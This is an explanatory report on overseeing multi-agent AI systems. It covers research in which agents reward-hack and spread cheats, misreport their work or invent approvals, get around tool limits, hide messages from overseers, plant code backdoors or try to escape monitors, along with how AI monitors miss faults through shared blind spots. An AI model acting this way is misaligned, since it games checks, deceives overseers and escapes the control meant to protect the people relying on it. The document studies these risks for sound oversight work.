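To divide attention between different kinds of task, Azevedo minimizes the total burden of oversight while requiring a certain amount of correct work. The burden rises with the square of the amount of work under oversight, so that concentrating on one kind of task becomes steadily more expensive. Up to a cap for each kind of task, the solution gives it a share proportional to

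*s* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)).

A kind of task receives the most review when agents get it right 75% of the time. One that agents get right 99% of the time receives only about 30% as much. According to Azevedo, this is because reviewing nearly perfect work rarely turns up an error, while very poor work mostly needs redoing.

That is sensible advice when all mistakes do about the same harm. Otherwise it could be dangerous, because the basic rule counts correct results without weighing the harm from wrong ones. An agent that deletes payment records correctly 99% of the time would get much less attention than one that formats reports correctly 75% of the time. The share in the formula also has two meanings. Azevedo defines it as how much of the work the agents handle under review, but explains it in terms of how much good the review does. A single number can't represent both when a company wants to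 give its most reliable agent more work and less review, as it often would.

The derivation also assumes that every result is either right or wrong and that the company can measure how often each agent is right. Azevedo tested the theory with synthetic simulations and a partly real, reconstructed workflow. These tests support the suggestion to correct the agents at the start of a chain first, since later agents inherit their errors. The suggestion also fits the earlier database design example.

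However, simulated reviewers don't get tired or bored as people do. In the example above, checking 85% of the work is enough only if the reviewer keeps catching 65% of the errors in it. If fatigue lowers that rate below about 56%, even checking everything won't meet the target.

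## How do groups of AI agents fail?

Neither Azevedo's formula nor the fan-out formula accounts for failures that can't be found by checking one agent's work at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until, in 2011, both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Testing either program against a competitor with a fixed price would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

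*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) explains that checking every component can't replace checking the whole system, because components can interact in ways that cause accidents even when each one works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander's legs and software failed together in this way. Groups of agents add another difficulty, because an agent can behave differently once it has seen what the others are doing.

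### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Each model had learned its own rule correctly, so a test of either one alone would have gone well. (The researchers set up the clash on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often such clashes occur.)

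*Conflict* happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources, such as a lake where every agent could fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. When one agent starts taking too much in games like this, the others often take more too.

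*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. An example comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% after adoption, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other. A regulator who inspected one station's software might have seen only the normal practice of responding to a rival's prices.

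A company that uses 40 of its own agents to move its payment records mainly risks miscoordination. Conflict becomes more likely when agents from several organizations share an environment, where Reid and colleagues expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures. Collusion can matter inside a single company if one agent is supposed to check another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, told to hide messages in ordinary text, got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

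### What the records of failed runs contain

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a taxonomy of the failures they found in *traces* (step-by-step records of what agents did in a run). It covers 1,642 traces from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Experts analyzed some of the traces to define 14 types of failure, and a language model then labeled the rest. The experts agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

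The 14 types fall into three categories. A little over 40% of the failures were problems of system design, such as an agent disobeying its task specification or losing the conversation history. Roughly a third were misalignments between agents, such as one ignoring another's input or failing to ask for clarification. Somewhat under a quarter were failures to check the result properly. The first category isn't unique to groups, since an agent working alone can also disobey its specification.

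These percentages are a poor guide to current systems because many of the runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may well fail in different proportions. The types of failure are likely to change more slowly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found two of the categories again in a forecasting experiment. In one case, an agent with the correct minority view gave it up when its peers criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents turned thin evidence from earlier ones into a confident probability without checking it. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted failed runs on puzzles and found 109 cases in which an agent moved without confirming the layout and 64 in which an agent stated an incorrect count without confirming it.

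Other work from 2026 looks for failures that could not appear in Cemri and colleagues' traces, which came from agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information, and adds failures such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the MAST traces for one kind of conflict between agents that use shared data at the same time, and found none. The traces record conversations and tool use, not changes to shared data, so this result does not show that such conflicts are rare. Two agents could make incompatible changes to one database, as in Anthropic's example, without leaving any sign in such traces.

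Even a complete trace doesn't make a group failure easy to explain. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators each read full traces of failed runs and named the agent and the step responsible. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale similar to Cemri and colleagues'. AI judges can also miss failures. *MASIF* (2026) used an AI judge to search 1,828 traces for implicit failures, which are problems in a group's process that can occur without an explicit error. Two people audited 45 of the traces and found 21 more implicit failures in 11 of them, but only five of the 21 were found by both. An overseer with a full record and plenty of time should therefore expect some disagreement about which agent went wrong.

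### When more agents do worse

How agents are organized may affect whether their errors spread or are contained. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task set, giving every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

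| Structure | How the agents communicate | Tasks solved | Extra work from errors, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Not at all; a final step joins their answers | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralized | Only through an orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | With every other agent, in rounds of debate | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | Through an orchestrator, and partly with one another | 45.2% | 5.1 |

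The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the traces, of how much extra computation the agents' failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that a single agent failed. Centralized groups failed 54%. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures, such as efficiency, the extra-computation factor did not significantly predict how well a group performed.

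Independent agents did worst because nobody compared their answers, so each mistake went straight into the final result. An orchestrator can cross-check the parts before combining them. Cross-checking helped most when an agent had left out something established earlier, an error with a rate of 24.1% in independent groups and 8.3% in centralized ones. But coordination can also cause failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments. The rate of these failures was 12.4% in hybrid groups, which had the most complicated communication rules, and 1.8% in centralized groups.

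Whether extra agents helped depended largely on the task. Centralized groups solved 63% of the financial problems, which divide naturally into separate lines of research, while a single agent solved 35%. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. One agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, and then used much of its budget on messages between them.

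Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because it rests on only six sets of tasks and the underlying pattern was suggestive but unconfirmed under a stricter statistical test. On the command-line tasks, a single agent solved 34%, which is below the threshold, yet centralized groups still did 19% worse.

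The budget also matters because it averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, very little for a modern agent, and every message between agents used some of it. A company that buys more computation for each agent it adds may get better results, as Lattimer and colleagues' mathematics teams suggest, but the computation needed per agent will still rise at some point. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent on app-building tasks was lowest with about eight agents and increased beyond that.

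### How cheating spreads

Errors of this kind pass from one agent to the next because nobody checks them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether agents that rarely break a rule alone will break it after seeing another agent do so. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, each a separate model session, and most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.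 Vaid preregistered each experiment's design, sample size and predictions before running it, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' previous submissions, which the system labeled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Agents that saw even one accepted cheat cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

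Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A manager might easily write that sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

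Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This may be partly because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

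A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. A warning about the faulty test, posted in the team's chat before the system had accepted anything, cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the record had no labels. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. When the honest agents gave warnings, this kept the final share to 12%.

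These rates vary widely with the model and the task. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Not all of Anthropic's models are this resistant. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models ten submissions from an agent that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own submissions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. These results suggest that a company has to test its models in the arrangement in which it uses them.

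### What a supervisor misses by sampling

Suppose the operator of the payment migration tests a subagent alone before the work begins. In Vaid's first experiment, that test would have found a 7% cheating rate, which the operator might have judged low enough to manage with occasional checks. But the same model cheated nearly every time once it could see an accepted cheat. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers still test AI systems in isolation, and this result shows that such tests can greatly underestimate cheating.

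Sampling during the work works better, but it tends to find the problem late. If one of the 40 agents is cheating and the operator reads the work of five chosen at random, the chance of picking that agent is 12.5%. If 12 are cheating, about the share that Vaid's networks reached, the chance of picking at least one is about 85%, but by then the operator has far more to repair. These figures assume that the operator recognizes the cheating, which is doubtful when the totals match.

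The operator may then misidentify the source of the problem. Suppose subagent 17 left refunds out of its totals and recorded its method in a shared log, and the system marked the batch as accepted. Correcting or replacing subagent 17 would leave the method in the log, where a replacement will read it, and other subagents may already be using it. In Vaid's results, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents that received only the earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Restarting the agents may therefore help, provided someone removes the method from the log first.

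### From the laboratory to working systems

A company shouldn't expect its own agents to fail at the rates found in these studies. Vaid's agents faced a test that no honest program could pass, which is a stronger temptation than most work offers, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Hu and colleagues trained their original cheaters under a grading system that rewarded cheating. Kim and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old. In some respects, the danger may be greater in a company than in the laboratory, because a quarter of the agents in Vaid's networks were planted to stay honest, and a company's shared files may last for months instead of five rounds.

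The conditions that let failures spread are easier to carry over, because a company can look for them directly. It can find out whether its agents read one another's accepted work, whether an automatic check decides what is accepted, and whether that check can pass work that is wrong. The payment migration meets all three if its subagents share a log, because its check accepts work whenever the totals match. Nobody has measured how often an agent in ordinary use produces the first bad example, and Vaid names this as a question for future research.

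### What an overseer needs to see

An overseer needs some view of the messages between agents, beginning with who communicates with whom. If one of forty agents is an orchestrator and the others talk only through it, there are 39 lines of communication, but if every agent can talk to every other, there are 780. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that a user receives a group's output but sees the behavior of individual agents only partly or indirectly. Diagnostic tools don't fully close this gap. Most of them rely on traces and don't explicitly account for the pattern of communication, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). An overseer can't read every message, for the same reasons they can't read all of the agents' output, and having other AI systems read the messages helps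 less if those systems share the agents' blind spots. With a map of the connections, the overseer can at least see which agents could have picked up a mistake from another.

Shared memory needs its own history, which should show who wrote each entry, which agents have read it, and what the system accepted and on the basis of which check. With that history, an operator who discovers the missing refunds can list the subagents that opened subagent 17's entry and examine those first. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after the work has passed tests the agents can't see, and that honest agents have a way to reverse an acceptance. Vaid also discusses an earlier study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

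The overseer must also be able to trace each assignment back to the person who requested it. Instructions can change as they pass between agents, so the record should show the original request beside the version each subagent received. It should also show how the orchestrator distributes work. Hu and colleagues found that orchestrators can favor agents that cheat, even when the orchestrators don't adopt the cheat themselves. An orchestrator that sends more batches to whichever subagent passes the most checks could give most of the migration to the one that drops refunds.

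Finally, someone has to count errors across the whole group. Looking for a shared effect is more reliable than searching for identical work. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The company could add up the refunds in all the new records and compare the sum with the total its bank paid out. The sum might be too low even if every subagent's totals matched, and the operator could check this before any subagent deletes a batch.

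## How much of the oversight can AI systems do?

An ordinary program can add up every refund in a database, but reading forty agents' logs for signs of a bad method takes something closer to judgment. People don't have time for it, so companies increasingly give the reading to other AI systems. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally. These monitors work fast, can look at everything and don't get tired. Their main weakness is that they tend to miss the same faults as one another, and often as the agents they check.

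### Jobs for an AI checker

AI systems can oversee agents most directly by screening actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two ways users could avoid Claude Code's approval prompts. A sandbox limits the harm the agent's tools can do by isolating them, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. Turning off all prompts requires no upkeep but is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise in which classifiers (models that sort actions into categories such as safe and dangerous) make most approval decisions for the user.

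Other checkers read the logs after the work is done. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies do this. Separate models review transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity, and people then judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond.

Screening and log reading suit different faults. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists actions that Claude should not have taken, all with minimal real-world impact. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Only screening could have prevented this, because a log reader would have found it after the form was sent. Claude also used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Shortening a URL looks harmless by itself, so a checker with the whole log is probably more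 likely to work out why Claude did it.

Long logs also need summarizing before a person can use them. *how anthropic and openai monitor frontier agent* describes several Anthropic tools that do this routinely. Software groups the records of many runs, names and summarizes the groups, and people review the results. An agent's own summary of its work can be misleading. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests, but its reasoning a few lines earlier mentioned that it had deleted one it couldn't convert. A separate system that read the reasoning or compared the files could have reported the deletion, but someone who read only the agent's summary would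 have seen only a claim of success.

Finally, a checker can decide what to escalate. At Anthropic, Claude now rates each of its own conversations for possible misuse and gives it a priority score for human review. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 1,000 conversations in a million were harmful, the method would flag about 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. Reviewers would therefore depend heavily on the priority score to decide where to start.

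Another limitation of the 78% is that it measures agreement with a second AI system, so harmful conversations that both systems miss don't lower it.

### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its own agents in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It measures this because people's agents now delegate dozens of tasks to subagents, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform.

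박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, lists three measures. *Coverage* is the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor, which was 100% in August. *Review latency* is how long a review takes. The *escalation rate* is how often monitoring leads to further steps. The monitors blocked 0.002% of actions, or one in 50,000, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

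Suppose the agents took 20 million actions in a week, or fewer than 100 a day for each of 30,000 agents. The monitors would then have blocked 400 actions, and people would have looked at one case for every 400,000 actions. No approval gate could work at that scale. The AI systems are doing nearly all the checking, and people see what those systems pass on.

Delay matters most when the action doesn't wait for the check. If a payment subagent deletes one batch every two minutes, it can delete 30 more during an hour-long review, before anyone can respond. If the subagent had to wait for the review, the hour would only delay its work.

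A monitor can check every action and still fail to recognize the bad ones. The low blocking rate doesn't show how many it catches. Ignoring false alarms, a monitor would block 0.002% of actions if it caught 90% of bad actions and about one action in 45,000 were bad, or if it caught only 10% and one in 5,000 were bad. To distinguish between these cases, outsiders would need to know how many known misbehaviors the monitors detect and to test the monitors themselves, as 박정환 notes. monika_j and Hobbhahn likewise separate the claim that monitors cover every internal use from the claims that they would detect a rogue deployment and that they deserve trust. Outside reviewers have found gaps in the coverage of companies' monitoring, some of which the companies have since closed.

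### Three checkers with one blind spot

A company that doubts its checker can add more checkers. Suppose three AI checkers examine every batch in the payment migration and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given faulty batch only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses occur because none of the checkers can recognize paired refunds. These cases make up 2% of all faults, and all three checkers miss them. Each checker also misses another 8% of faults for separate reasons, but these misses overlap across all three checkers for only about 0.05% of faults. Together the checkers miss about 2% of faults, twenty times as many as three independent checkers would.

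| AI checkers | Missed out of 10,000 faults, if independent | Missed out of 10,000 faults, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 265 |
| 3 | 10 | 205 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 |

With the shared cause, the second checker helps a lot, the third helps a little, and a hundred more would still leave 200 faults. This example illustrates Sagan's warning about redundancy.

A weaker check with different blind spots can reduce missed faults more than another good one. If two checkers miss 265 faults, adding a third checker of the same kind would reduce that to 205. A crude test that misses 30% of faults, independently of the AI checkers, would reduce it to about 80. The comparison with the bank's total is such a test because it works even if nobody involved has heard of paired refunds.

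### How alike language models err

The one-fifth in that example is invented, but real models' errors overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The measure leaves out questions that either model got right, so two models don't count as similar merely because both are accurate.

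The overlap was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. The study acknowledges that some of this may be because certain wrong answers are nearly right, and capable models are more likely than poor ones to choose them. This is still a problem for oversight, because plausible mistakes that all capable models tend to make are the hardest kind for those models to catch.

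The 60% can't directly replace the one-fifth in the earlier arithmetic, because an exam question has several wrong answers, while a checker who passes a faulty batch can be wrong in only one way. The relevant figure for checkers is how often they fail on the same batch, and a company would have to measure that on its own work.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues studied how a model's similarity to other models affects the grades it gives them. Their measure of similarity uses the questions that models get right as well as the ones they get wrong, and the probabilities they assign to each answer. The judges included Google's Gemma 2 27B, which graded about 8,700 answers from each of several dozen models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when the analysis accounted for those models' accuracy.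 Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

This counts against the common practice of building monitors from a developer's own models, and against self-assessment, which goes further by having a model check itself. Self-assessment is practical because the model has already processed the conversation, so a check adds only a short instruction and a few words of output, and the checks improve whenever the model does. Zhang and colleagues also report that it uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But they use it to catch harmful requests from users, and a model that can recognize a request for help with a break-in may still miss its own mistakes. A subagent that mistakes refunds for duplicates would probably make the same mistake when reviewing its work.

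Both 2025 studies used models that are now old, and exam questions are very different from agents' logs. More recent evidence concerns whether the logs still contain enough information for oversight. A monitor may read an agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the reasoning that the model writes out as it works), or both. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the properties that make it possible to catch an agent this way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Adding a monitor from another developer might reduce shared blind spots, but it wouldn't help with evidence missing from the logs.

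### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

An agent may also be more capable than anything the company trusts to check it. One proposed answer is *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat more capable one. If that goes well, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a still more capable third, and so on.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping its oversight. They then estimated how often nested oversight would succeed, using the best number of steps, when the final Houdini is 400 Elo points above the first Guard in general ability. Elo is a rating system from chess, and they took the models' ratings from a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out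 of eleven against them.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep a fictional company's AI from escaping for five simulated months | 9.4% |

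The debate result looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas a player who acted at random would almost never win the other games.

The games differ in how much each side gains from being more capable. In Mafia, extra ability helped the villagers more than it helped the deceiver. In Debate and Wargames, it helped the Guards and made almost no difference to the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than auditors because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Auditors caught the working ones about as often whichever model had written them. A good record at spotting lies in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model can audit code, and a company can't assume that a checker's skill on one task carries over to another.

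The value of extra steps depends on who has the advantage when both sides are equally capable. If a Guard's rating in a particular game is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both sides, the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the Guard, and the game favors Guards by 400 points. In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind after that advantage and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. All four have to win, so the whole chain succeeds 0.76⁴ ≈ 33% of the time. If the game favors neither side, the extra steps reduce the chance of success from 1% with a single step to about 0.3% with four.

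These estimates aren't forecasts, because Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the rest by extending fitted lines. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest auditors, so the 10% depends heavily on how the lines were extended. The models were deceptive because the researchers instructed them to be, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but if the first Guard wrongly trusts a model, that model supervises the next step, and the error could undermine every step above it.

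### Does AI checking only move the problem?

Critics can fairly ask who checks an AI checker. If another AI system does, the same question applies to that system, and if a person does, the company seems to be relying on human oversight again.

But the person it started with may not have been catching much. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a software vendor's article, reports on a trial of Claude Code that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. People's low catch rate is much stronger evidence against approval prompts than the 97% approval rate, whether they missed the commands because they were tired of the prompts or couldn't tell which commands were dangerous.

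If the person's misses and the check's misses were independent, having the same person approve everything the check let through would reduce the share of missed commands from 11% to 9.5%. That small gain could easily disappear if people took less care because they knew a machine had checked first. The trial covered one product, whose maker has an interest in automatic checks. Also, spotting a dangerous command is easier to automate than noticing that a valid-looking deletion destroys the only correct record. Still, there is little reason to prefer a person for quick decisions about single commands.

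Overseeing a monitor instead of the agents themselves can also make the job smaller. Nobody can supervise 20 million actions a week, but a small team can study the one monitor that handles them all and test it as often as it likes. The danger is that nobody will test it and its failures will go unnoticed, because a week without alarms looks the same whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed something. A reported approval from an AI reviewer may also be false, since some of the agents in Zhang's study made such approvals up. Even when a reviewer rejects a cheat, agents may still copy it.

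### What people still have to check

A company can have AI systems screen individual actions, do the first read of every log and rank cases for review. They can also write the summaries, as long as the reader can open the underlying records and a different agent did the work. People still have to decide what counts as a fault, which the payment company's checkers can't work out from matching totals.

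People also have to find out what the checkers miss. Reading a random sample of the actions that passed works poorly when faults are rare. If one passed action in 1,000 is bad, someone who reads 50 of them has about a 5% chance of seeing one. Planting faults is more efficient. If a checker catches all of 29 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of faults of that kind, because a checker that missed 10% would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the checker would have to catch all of 299 planted faults. The company has to repeat the test when it changes the checker or the agents. It should also give several checkers the same faults to learn whether they miss the same ones.

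Planted faults only test for problems that somebody has thought of. The operator would probably plant wrong totals and missing customers, which the checkers may well catch. The database owner could plant a batch in which a subagent has deleted the second half of a paired refund. For faults that neither would think of, the company needs evidence that doesn't come from its agents or AI checkers, such as the bank's record of what it paid out.

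## Who should be able to stop or redirect the agents?

Finding a fault helps only if whoever finds it can act on it, or can quickly reach someone who can. In the payment migration, the first to notice something odd about the refunds might be the database owner, an AI checker or one of the 39 subagents. On aircraft carriers, every sailor has a duty to stop flights that look dangerous, and officers defer to specialists when the work speeds up. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) made an early proposal to extend such practices to AI. An AI system would have a model of its own and its operators' expertise, so that it could send each problem to the right person. It would also watch the people around it for overconfidence, complacency and similar problems, and have the power to halt operations when it found them. The short paper contains no experiments,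 and it leaves open when people or other agents should treat an AI system as the expert.

### What deference to expertise requires

Deferring to an expert works only if others can tell who the expert is, the expert reports truthfully and with calibrated confidence, and someone remains answerable for the result. (Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of claims made with 90% confidence turn out to be right.) People don't always meet these conditions, and agents meet them less reliably.

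| Condition | The database owner | One subagent | 39 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can identify the expert | Colleagues have seen years of their work | Needs test results from the same kind of task | Depends on what each copy has read |
| Reports are truthful and calibrated | Usually, though pride or a deadline can interfere | Unknown until someone compares its claims with results | Also unknown, and agreement may only reflect a shared mistake |
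| Someone stays answerable | The database owner | The person who chose to rely on it | The same person, who must also find out which copy acted |

An agent's title is poor evidence of expertise. An orchestrator can call a subagent its "refund specialist" by adding a line to the subagent's instructions, but that line doesn't give the subagent any knowledge of the company's refunds. Xian and colleagues conclude that a group of agents can't simply adopt the structure of the human organization it imitates, partly because agents have trouble keeping to their assigned roles over a long exchange. Another reason they give is that an agent's incentives come from whatever reward its designers specified, not from a contract and a career as an employee's do.

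A company can measure a subagent's calibration. If a subagent says it is 95% sure about each of 200 batches, it should be wrong about 10 or so. If it is wrong about 40, the operator can treat its "95%" as 80%. Truthfulness is harder to measure, since an agent that misreports its work may also misreport its confidence.

Copies of one model have the same training, so none is inherently more capable than the others. But if only one copy has opened a file that explains paired refunds, it may have more relevant information on that question than all the others combined. The other 38 copies may agree because they make the same mistake. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) report in *The Six Sigma Agent* a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of repeated runs of one model, where 0 means the errors are unrelated. Making the model's output more random lowered this to 0.18, and mixing models from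 different families lowered it to about 0.08.

### Do teams of language models follow their best member?

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow a teammate who knows more. Each team had four models, which answered separately, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, taken from research on human teams, they ranked 15 items by how useful each would be after a crash landing on the moon. The researchers gave one member the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. They scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its position in NASA's.

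The teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's own when the researchers didn't say who the expert was, and 82% higher when they named the expert and urged the others to defer. In a similar task about a fire on a yacht, the figures were 56% and 59%. Naming the expert seemed to help in a third task, choosing a student president, where the excess error fell from 99% to 74%. In the older psychology experiments that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams that know who their expert is generally do as well as the expert.

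The transcripts suggest that the knowledge got lost through compromise. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. Another member praised the expert's points, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they didn't test that. The ranking tasks used small models from 2024, which may be worse at deferring to experts than current ones.

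The researchers also gave teams of stronger models 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Different models were right on different questions, so the expert changed from one question to the next.

| Test | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | Ideal choice of member for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
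| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that teams lose 6% to 41% of their expert's performance, based on comparing the first column with the last. No company can use the ideal in the last column, so the best single model is a more practical comparison. Teams that didn't know who the expert was scored between 0.5 and 10.5 points below that model, but with only 100 questions per test, most of those gaps could be due to chance. Teams that did know beat the best single model on four of the five tests. However, the researchers could name the expert on each question only because they already knew which models had answered it correctly.

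Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams have more trouble using expertise than finding it. The ranking tasks fit that conclusion, but on three of the five tests, finding the expert seems to have been the larger difficulty, because naming the expert closed more than half of the gap between the team and the ideal.

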